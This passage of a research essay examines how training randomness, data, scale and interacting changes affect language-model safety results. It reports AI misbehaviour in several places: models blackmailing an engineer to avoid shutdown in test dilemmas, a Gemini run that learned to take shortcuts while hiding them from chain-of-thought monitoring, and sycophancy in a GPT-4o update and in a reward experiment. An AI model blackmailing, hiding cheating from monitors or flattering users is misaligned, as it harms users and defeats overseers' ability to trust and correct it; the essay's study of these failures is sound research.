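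| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data and different run | 0.779 |

A new post-training seed hardly changed which requests a model failed on. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation between two models' failures by 0.173, and changing the dataset as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 datasets, the correlation was highest between models that differed only in post-training seed and lowest between models trained on different datasets. The way of wording a request that most often defeated one model was also the most effective against 67% of models from the same pretraining run, but against only 27% of models from another run on the same data.

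To test whether the pretraining seed determines a model's weak points, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. After post-training, models from different runs with this seed had an average correlation of 0.844. On the same dataset, the average was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run, so sharing a seed made the models only slightly more alike. When two runs shared only their initial weights or only the order of their data, Chang and colleagues detected no increase. Most of what the models from one run had in common came from that particular run, including the small differences that no seed controls.

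The dataset mattered much more for how often a model failed. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's average failure rate and attributed 49% of the variance between models to the pretraining dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%), and they depend on how varied the datasets are. Still, about half of the variation came from differences between runs and seeds that nobody had chosen.

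A developer who trains one model on each of two datasets to find out which leads to safer models can get the order wrong. Chang and colleagues compared such one-against-one results with the averages of all six models for each dataset, and the single models gave the opposite order in 23.4% of cases. A single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its dataset's average, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages themselves. Using three base models reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

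The automatic judge missed many refusals, and a check of its decisions lowered the average failure rate from about 53% to about 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, models from the same run again resembled each other more than models from different runs. A more serious limit is that the largest models had only 1 billion parameters, because larger pretraining runs cost much more to repeat. Smaller models with 150 and 300 million parameters showed the same pattern, but nobody knows whether it holds for the far larger models that companies release.

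### What a few runs can show

Fraser and colleagues point out that researchers who study the safety of fine-tuned models usually run each experiment only once, because the computation is expensive. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) also gives results from single runs. Its confidence intervals describe only the outputs of the finished models, so another training run could fall outside them. Other researchers do a few runs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studies models that behave badly in general after training on bad advice in one area, reports results from three seeds for each fine-tuned model.

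Suppose all of a developer's runs succeed. If the technique fails in a share f of runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this probability 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three successful runs are therefore compatible with a technique that fails more often than it works. To claim with 95% confidence that a technique fails in at most 5% of runs, a developer needs 59 runs with no failures. One failure in three runs is even less informative. It is compatible with any failure rate from about 1% to 91%, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not conclude that their method fails about one time in three.

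Comparing two techniques by their average scores can also take many runs. If the scores vary with standard deviation σ, and a developer wants a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each technique needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a σ of about 4.4 points. They would have needed about 11 runs of each method to confirm their largest difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

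In the running example, the developers already have one failure. Suppose that a good technique fails in 5% of runs and a bad one in 80%, and that before the run the developers thought each equally likely. After one failure, the probability that the technique is bad is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. If k new runs then succeed, it falls to

0.8 × 0.2ᵏ / (0.8 × 0.2ᵏ + 0.05 × 0.95ᵏ).

The right-hand column of the next table repeats the calculation for a less obviously bad technique, one that fails in 30% of runs.

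| Successful reruns after one failure | "Bad" means 80% of runs fail | "Bad" means 30% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 86% |
| 1 | 77% | 82% |
| 2 | 41% | 77% |
| 3 | 13% | 71% |
| 4 | 3% | 64% |

Even in the easier case, there is still a 41% chance that the technique is bad after two clean reruns, though that result would reassure many developers. In the harder case, it takes 14 clean reruns to bring that chance below 10%.

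The starting odds also matter. Developers who were 90% confident in the technique before the failure would put the probability that it is bad at 64% after the failure and 7% after two clean reruns. More runs bring their estimate closer to a sceptic's, which is a reason to spend money on reruns rather than argue about the first run.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, meaning that once the technique's failure rate is known, one run's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. Li's three identical runs broke this assumption completely. Runs that share a faulty data file or a faulty machine also break it, because the same fault can ruin all of them.

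Reruns that start from the same base model are a more common problem. Repeating only the post-training takes much less compute, but every new run inherits the same pretraining. Chang and colleagues attributed 32 parts of the variance they measured to pretraining runs and 19 to post-training seeds. The average of ten post-training runs on one base model would have a variance of 32 + 19/10, or 33.9, compared with 51 for a single model with its own pretraining run. For estimating how often models trained on that dataset fail, those ten runs are therefore only as informative as 51/33.9, or about one and a half, fully separate runs.

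If the developers claimed only that preference training would work on their own base model, repeating the post-training tests that claim. If they meant that it works on base models of this kind, ten successful runs on one base model are weaker evidence, because they could all result from the same good luck with that base model.

Developers can also mislead themselves by retraining until a run succeeds and then calling the earlier failures unlucky. If a technique fails in 80% of runs, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is still 67%, so a developer who does this can usually defend a bad technique. Developers can avoid this by fixing the number of reruns in advance and reporting all of them.

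### Whether a single run can malfunction

When a run fails by chance, it is unclear whether anything has malfunctioned. Floridi and colleagues distinguish two ways a single copy of a product can malfunction. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car when normal motors of its type would succeed. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if it hits the target as often as others of its type. A copy misfunctions if it can do its job but has a harmful side effect that normal copies lack, like a camera that takes good pictures but burns its user.

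"On Malfunctioning Software" argues that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because all copies contain the same instructions and none can be less reliable than the rest unless the hardware is at fault. In 2008, for example, an update to the online game EVE Online included a file with the same name as an essential Windows file, and thousands of computers would no longer start. The fault was in the update's design, so every copy had it.

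Floridi and colleagues wrote about ordinary programs, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. Their argument applies to copies of a trained model. If a company puts the same weights on a thousand servers, no copy is less truthful than the others, apart from hardware faults and small rounding differences. But the argument doesn't apply to models trained with the same recipe and different seeds. These models belong to one type in the sense that the same description produced them all, but Chang and colleagues found that some failed more often than others. Like a manufactured starter motor, such a model can therefore be worse than one could justifiably expect of its type, which counts as dysfunction under Floridi and colleagues' definition.

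One could count the seed as part of the recipe, so that models with different seeds are different types. In a fully deterministic program, this saves the argument of Floridi and colleagues, because every run of the complete recipe produces the same model. But the same-seed reruns of Chang and colleagues produced noticeably different models from the same data and code. Even if the GPUs caused these differences, the exception that Floridi and colleagues make for hardware does not cover them. That exception is meant for hardware that fails, such as a fan that stops and lets a processor overheat, and these GPUs were working normally.

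The definition also depends on what people can justifiably expect. If preference training fails in 80% of runs, a model with 9% false statements is as good as anyone should expect, like the cheap dart gun, and the technique deserves the criticism. If it fails in 5% of runs, the same model is much worse than people could expect, so it dysfunctions. Judging a single run therefore requires the results of other runs. Floridi and colleagues warn against comparing a broken dart gun only with other broken ones. Developers can make the opposite mistake by comparing a failed run only with the successes they chose to publish.

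They also point out that a missile in perfect order can miss its target. Someone might likewise say that the training process worked properly and was unlucky this time. That may be true of the process, but the model will still make false statements for as long as anyone uses it.

Misfunction, the other kind of malfunction, can also occur in training. Suppose every run brings false statements below 2%, but one resulting model also refuses to answer ordinary medical questions. That model misfunctions. If all the models refuse such questions, and a comparable technique could avoid the problem, the technique itself misfunctions.

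The comparison with manufactured goods is weaker for repairs. A mechanic can find the missing teeth and replace the motor, but after an unlucky run there may be no damaged part to find, and the only remedy may be to train again.

### When an unlucky seed explains a failure

Developers who blame a failed run on an unlucky seed are saying that the technique sometimes fails and that this was one of those times. They can't also say that somebody carried out the technique wrongly, because a run with an unlucky seed still follows the technique, unless the written description names a seed and the run used a different one. Bad luck can be a real diagnosis, but only if the developers said beforehand how often they expected the technique to fail.

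Suppose the developers had claimed in advance that at most 10% of runs would fail. After the original run fails, they do ten more, each with a new seed and nothing else changed. If the true failure rate is 10%, there is a 26% chance that two or more of these runs will fail, but only about a 1% chance that four or more will. If at most one fails, the developers can reasonably call the original run unlucky. Even ten successes would not prove their claim, because at 95% confidence they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The developers would need 29 successes in a row to bring that upper bound below 10%. If four runs fail, the claim is almost certainly false, and the original failure was an ordinary result of the technique.

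If the developers didn't state a failure rate before the first run, they have nothing to compare the reruns with. They can use the results to state one for future runs, but calling the first run unlucky adds nothing to the fact that it failed.

To determine whether the seed itself caused a failure, developers also need to repeat the failed run with the same seed. If the program is deterministic, the failure will recur exactly, and if other seeds rarely fail, they can attribute it to this seed. They could then look for the cause, such as an unfortunate group of examples at the start. If the program isn't deterministic, the same seed may succeed the second time. If it fails no more often than other seeds over repeated runs, the original run was unlucky but the seed had little to do with it. Developers also can't rely on a lucky seed to produce a good model again in such a program.

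A technique that sometimes fails can still be useful if developers can recognise the failures. For example, they might train five models and release the one that makes the fewest false statements. Selecting from five models is a different technique from training one, with a different cost and failure rate, and developers should describe it that way. Selection also helps only with faults that their test measures. Someone who had picked the best of the six speech models by LibriSpeech score would have relied on a difference of 0.04 points, and could easily have chosen the one that did worst on Common Voice.

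## Changing the data, the base model and the scale

Rerunning a recipe with new seeds changes nothing else about it. Most developers also expect a technique to work with other data, on another base model and at a larger size. If it fails after such a change, they can blame the new conditions, but that defence is fair only if what they changed was not part of the technique.

### Techniques that consist mostly of data

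Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss whatever the examples are, so "fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour" describes very little unless the examples are specified. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared several sets of examples that all fit this description. It addressed a problem the company had found in 2025, when models from several developers misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The study's tests give the model a chance to reach its goal unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

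The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. They then had the model answer again with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its uncertainty and act openly, and deleted the instruction before training. The new answers explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the temptation. In a very different dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, so the assistant never had to act in one.

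| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

A reviewer who checked only whether the assistant behaved well in every transcript would have approved all four datasets. The advice data also depended on a detail that is easy to miss, which is that Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

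The last two rows of the table look equally good only on this test. On a broader automated audit, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had used the similar dilemmas in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after the new methods. The two models differ in many other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

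The rule is that a detail belongs to the technique if changing it changes whether the promised result occurs, so the way the answers are written belongs to this technique. If a developer promised a rate below 5% but described the data only as "examples of good behaviour", some datasets that fit the description would fulfil the promise and others wouldn't. Someone who used the 15% dataset and missed the promised rate would still have followed the developer's description.

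Kutasov and colleagues also considered two explanations for Claude's misbehaviour. The training might have rewarded it by accident, or might not have covered such situations, because nearly all the safety data were chats in which the model had no tools to act with. They favour the second explanation, which could be true even if every training program worked perfectly. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which would be odd if the rewards encouraged it. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model were continuing a story about some other AI and drawing on fiction in its pretraining data.

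If fiction contributed to the behavior, different fiction might reduce it. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. None of this material targeted the test scenarios, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

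A similar method had much less effect at OpenAI. The company's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. On more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The two companies used different documents, base models and tests. Their later training also differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in that experiment targeted harmlessness, which may be why its benefit survived. Kutasov and colleagues expected such differences, and warn that other organisations may find that details Anthropic has not documented are important.

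Despite the successes, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summarises experience and gives no measured rate, but it agrees with the result for the similar dilemmas. A developer who claims that a technique makes models honest therefore has to specify the situations in which it does so, and test some that don't resemble the training data.

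Nobody can yet predict well how a change of data will affect tendencies it wasn't meant to change. A research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies, measured the effect on all 24, and invited outsiders to predict the results. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026), whose title refers to an entry named Quine, reports that the best outside entry had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, or 0.28 if the predictions it left blank are counted as predictions of no effect. The highest possible score was about 0.85. The entry beat chance, but a developer who changes datasets still has to measure the side effects.

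### Changes that fail only together

Developers often change several things between one run and the next. Suppose a model fails a safety test 2% of the time, and the developers then raise the learning rate and adopt a new data mixture. The new model fails 30% of the time. They train the two missing combinations and get these invented rates:

| | Old data mixture | New data mixture |
|---|---|---|
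| Old learning rate | 2% | 4% |
| Higher learning rate | 3% | 30% |

The higher learning rate alone adds 1 point and the new data alone add 2, so if the effects simply added up, the last cell would be 5%. The difference is the interaction:

30 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 25 points.

Multiplying the odds of failure instead of adding the rates would predict about 6%, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the result away.

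An investigator who changes one thing at a time can reach opposite conclusions, depending on which run they start from. Each change looks harmless when made alone to the good run. But if they start from the bad run, each change looks like the whole cause, because restoring the old learning rate lowers the failures from 30% to 4% and restoring the old data lowers them to 3%. Two teams could therefore each run a clean experiment and conclude that the other team's change caused the failures.

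One of the two changes may be a departure from the technique even if neither alone accounts for the failure. If the written technique specified the old learning rate and somebody mistyped it, the run departed from the technique, and correcting the learning rate removes most of the failure. The typo is still an implementation error, even though it would have done little harm with the old data. If the description allowed both learning rates and both data mixtures, the run followed the technique, and a claim that every permitted setting works is false.

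Training every combination of changes is called a factorial experiment. Engstrom and colleagues used one to test 16 combinations of four additions to PPO. With k changes of two versions each there are 2ᵏ combinations, so ten changes need 1,024 runs without any repeats. Interactions also take more repetition to detect than single effects. Suppose single runs vary with standard deviation σ and each combination has n runs. The interaction between two changes combines four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n, compared with 2σ²/n for the difference between two combinations. With the σ of 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues found for failure rates, a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 20 runs per combination, or 80 in all. A 25-point interaction would be clear after one or two runs per combination.

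Developers can reduce the number of runs by testing a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, but then some effects can't be distinguished from others. In the extreme case, someone who trains only the top-left and bottom-right cells knows that the failure rate rose by 28 points but can't tell how much each change contributed.

Researchers can sometimes test a full set of combinations without any retraining. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides the work of a search agent, a model that looks things up over several turns, into four roles. Either the original model or the one trained with reinforcement learning can fill each role, which gives 16 combinations to test. The method then credits each role with its Shapley value, the average contribution from switching that role to the trained model, taken over every order in which the roles could be switched. These values add up to the total gain, but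 they don't show interactions on their own. In the invented table, changing the learning rate adds 1 point if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 13.5. The data change gets 14.5, which brings the total to 28. These values suggest two moderately harmful changes, although each was nearly harmless without the other. Anyone who reports Shapley values should therefore show the full table as well.

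### Attributing a change to a training pressure

A factorial experiment compares finished runs, but researchers have also begun to measure, step by step, how reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), which quantifies the training pressures that make traits spread or disappear. A trait is a property of a model's behaviour, such as deceiving the user. TSD is meant to identify the pressure that caused a bad trait, and to give people who disagree about why a model became misaligned measurements they can all check, in place of arguments. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

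A separate paper shows how such an accounting can work. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start with a score s for how much of the trait an answer has. The trait level T is the average score over all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. An update changes those probabilities. For each answer, let ω be its new probability divided by its old one. The new trait level is then the average of ωs under the old probabilities, E[ωs]. Since the probabilities still add up to 1, the average of ω is 1, and the change is

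ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

This is the main part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait spreads if the answers that have it tend to gain probability, whether or not the reward has anything to do with the trait. (When researchers measure a trait inside the network, its score for a given answer can itself change, which adds a second term.)

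Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that it agrees with the user in 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, or 40% overall. One update makes every right answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely. Agreement rises to

0.5 × 1.2 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 20% = 44%,

although the program rewarded only correctness. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

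They produced it in a language model with 500 million parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from another person, and earned a reward only for the right answer. The share of suggestions that were right ranged from 10% to 90% across the training conditions. The researchers measured how far a wrong suggestion changed the model's answers to 512 other questions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The sum of the covariances closely matched the directly measured change in three runs per condition.

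A careful developer would ask for the reward used in this experiment, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the code. The flattery came from a property of the prompts that a description such as "reinforcement learning on correct answers" omits.

The Price equation alone can't identify the cause of a change. It holds for any update, including one that a bug produced, because it follows from the definition of an average. If someone had reversed the reward, the covariance would correctly show that the bad answers gained probability, but not why. Soubki and colleagues can blame the suggestions because they varied the suggestions' accuracy and kept the reward the same. Attributing a trait to a training pressure requires that kind of experiment as well as the equation.

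*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses measurements of the fine-tuned model to predict the effects of reinforcement learning before it starts. This is a harder test than explaining the effects afterwards. The prediction is based on a replicator equation, also from evolutionary theory. In the equation's simplest form, the log-odds of a behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)), change at a steady rate proportional to the behaviour's advantage, which is how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The developers fitted the constant of proportionality to a single run. With the same constant, they correctly predicted whether particular misbehaviours would become more or less common under different reward functions.

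The equation also shows why a low starting rate isn't very reassuring. If a behaviour's log-odds rise by 0.05 per step, it goes from 1% to only 2.7% in 20 steps but reaches 50% by step 92. A developer who stopped a small test after 20 steps could easily miss it. The starting model also matters because a behaviour has to occur before training can reinforce it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls one such pattern "rich-get-richer", and the group studies what a model has learned about alignment before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

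An effect of reinforcement learning on one model may be absent in another. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to detect whether a model comes to care about pleasing whatever grades it, and tracked this during training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. One replication by one person can't show which difference between the experiments was responsible, but it is enough reason for any claim that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward to name the base model.

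### Carrying settings to a larger model

Even when the data stay the same, a learning rate that suits a small model may ruin the training of a large one. Developers tune small models because tuning large ones takes too much compute, and then have to guess the large model's settings. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues applied maximal update parametrization (μP) to this problem in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). It replaces some of the guessing with a rule for adjusting settings as the model gets larger.

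A single layer shows the reason for the rule. Each output is a sum over n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, where n is the layer's width. Adam's first step changes every weight by about the learning rate α, regardless of the gradient's size. These changes all push the output in the same direction, so if the inputs have size about 1, the output moves by about αn. With α = 0.001, it moves by about 0.26 in a layer 256 wide and by about 8 in a layer 8,192 wide, which is a very large change if the output typically has size 1. μP therefore divides the learning rate for such layers by the increase in width, here 32, and also adjusts the initial weights and the last layer. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large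 model's pretraining.

μP changes what counts as following the technique when someone judges a failed run. If the technique's description gives the μP rule for the learning rate, the correct number changes with model width, so a developer who copied the small model's number into the large run did not follow the technique. If the description instead sets the rate at 0.001 for every size, the same developer did follow it, even though that rate produces much larger updates in wide models.

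Recent work has found limits to the rule. The original theory concerns width, but Dey and colleagues (2025) showed that the best settings can still shift as a model gets deeper, and they proposed an extension called CompleteP to address this. Kosson and colleagues (2025) questioned the explanation for why the rule works. In their experiments with language models, μP's assumption about how a layer's inputs line up with its updates held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay kept the updates comparable across widths. The effect of μP was mostly like that of raising the learning rate more gradually at the start. A developer who reports using μP without reporting the weight decay may therefore have left out the more important part.

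μP also aims at a good training loss in pretraining. It offers no assurance about post-training, where Mahadik and Golebiowski found that DPO's best learning rate changes with model size, and none about whether the larger model will be honest.

### What small runs predict

Even with suitable settings, the ranking of two techniques may change with model size. The DataDecide project, whose base models Chang and colleagues used, measured how often the ranking of pretraining datasets changes in this way. Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on 25 datasets and checked, for each pair of datasets, whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better model with 1 billion parameters. The share of pairs for which it did, called the decision accuracy, was about 80% for small models with 150 million parameters, compared with 50% for guessing.

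With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so about 60 of them came out in the wrong order. For the same compute, fitting curves to results from several small model sizes gave no better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size. Changing the measure from the number of right answers to the probability a small model gave the right answer helped more, and made several benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the large model's compute. A small model may get nearly every hard question wrong, but these probabilities can still show which dataset it is learning something from.

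These figures are for knowledge and skill. Safety may be harder to predict, because Chang and colleagues' comparisons between single models of the same size ranked two datasets in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time, and differences in scale could add more error.

Direct evidence about alignment at different model sizes is scarce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop post-training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging, but a company may need to extrapolate by a factor of a hundred or more, and existing benchmarks already measured these failures well. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods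 to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, though they say they have no systematic evidence about scale.

Researchers know more about predicting rewards. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments and fitted the success rate R on separate test problems with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

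Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling the run approaches, M is the compute at which the run has made half of its gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted the second half well.

Small experiments can mislead because A and M are separate. For example, two invented recipes might both start at 30%, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling (A) of 60% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours (M), while the second has a ceiling of 70% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours the first leads by 45% to 38%. They are level at 8,000 hours, and after 100,000 the second leads by about 68% to 60%. A developer who chose after a short run would pick the recipe that does worse in a long one. Khatri and colleagues found that many details, such as how the program normalises advantages,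 mainly affect how fast a run improves, while some other choices change the ceiling.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen and colleagues predict the weights themselves. Across 13 models and 10 algorithms, the dominant part of the change in the weights followed a nearly straight line during training. By extending that line from early checkpoints, they kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance and sped up training by as much as 2.5 times.

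All of this concerns what the reward measures. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, the model grew more flattering while it was being rewarded for correct answers, so a developer who relied only on a forecast of the reward, even an accurate one, would have had no warning. The Beam forecasts do cover misbehaviour, but they start from the same model that is about to be trained, and its developers must already know which misbehaviours to measure.

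### The cost of repeating a large run

Small runs carry so much weight because large ones are too expensive to repeat. Madaan and colleagues, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their seed, each on 210 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so each run took about

6 × 7 billion × 210 billion ≈ 9 × 10²¹ operations.

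Few universities could afford ten such runs. Yet training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model with published compute figures, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 400 times as many as all ten runs together. Meta reported using nearly 31 million GPU-hours, so repeating the training once would cost about $62 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. It takes 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a technique fails in at most 5% of runs. Those runs would cost $3.6 billion and take about 13 years on 16,000 GPUs.

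Companies therefore repeat what they can afford to. They can rerun the post-training on one base model, although all those runs share any chance effects from training the base model. They can repeat whole runs at a small size and assume that larger runs vary about as much, which nobody has checked for the largest models. Or they can use the same technique on successive generations of models. These runs are full size, but the data, the architecture and much of the code change between them, so something other than the technique could explain a success.

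A company that does only one large training run can compare the result with a forecast made in advance. Suppose small models trained with the developers' technique make false statements in 6%, 4% and 3% of their answers as size increases, and the developers predict 2% for the large model. If the actual rate is 9%, either something went wrong in the run or the technique stops working at that size, and the comparison doesn't show which.

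One next step that needs little compute is to train small models several times, using the code, data files and rules for the settings from the large run. If the small models now do badly too, the fault is in something the runs share, such as a reversed file, and the developers can look for it with more small runs. If they reach 3% as before, the shared files are probably sound, and the remaining possible causes are faulty hardware, code that runs only at large scale, bad luck and the model's size. Hardware tests and comparisons with a reference run can check for some of these. To separate bad luck from size, the developers would have to train the large model again.

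## Applying the tests to failures at AI companies

AI companies have described several failures in enough detail for outsiders to check them against the three conditions for blaming a run: the technique was stated beforehand, the run departed from it in a way that can be identified without knowing the outcome, and correcting the departure removes the failure in repeated runs. None of the four cases below fully meets all three.

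### A penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to check whether the model is cheating. This works only if training doesn't reward or penalize the model for what its reasoning contains. Otherwise, the model can learn to omit the incriminating parts and continue to cheat.

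*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google made this mistake. The developers wanted to penalise shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

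If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Silent shortcuts would have about quadrupled, while the ones the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

Google treats the run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The first condition is met if that rule was already in force, which a dated copy could show. The second condition is easier to check, because an investigator can change only the reasoning in some transcripts and see whether the reward changes, without knowing how the trained model behaves. For the third, Google looked at a comparable run in which the reward did not depend on the reasoning, and the model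 mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning cheating, although several pairs of otherwise identical runs would be better. It does not show that the corrected method reduces shortcuts, which needs a separate test.

Anthropic has more than once accidentally exposed a model's reasoning to the reward during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error did this in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had also affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, was exposed too, but apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid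 this. If so, the exposure can't be called a departure from a settled rule.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The smaller error would have been much harder to find this way, since 100 samples would include an affected one at most 1% of the time.

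In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company traced the exposed reasoning to several misconfigurations. In April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its production training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them. Rewards and tasks must now follow an agreed specification, so future investigators will be able to compare a run with a written standard.

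OpenAI found through automated checks that it, too, had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outsiders before publishing them, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says OpenAI changed the draft to address the most important criticisms. OpenAI's training runs therefore clearly departed from the intended method, but no failure has been demonstrated that the departure could explain.

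Anthropic may have a failure with a different cause. Redwood Research's post includes a guess that Claude's reasoning reveals much less than that of OpenAI's models, mainly because Claude does not separate its reasoning sharply from its answers. Ordinary training on the answers may therefore change the reasoning as well. If that is right, correcting the accident alone would not make Claude's reasoning much more open, and the third condition would fail.

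### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company wanted to give the model a more intuitive personality and make better use of feedback from users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed itself for focusing on short-term feedback and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed within days and gave more detail. OpenAI normally tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with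 a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

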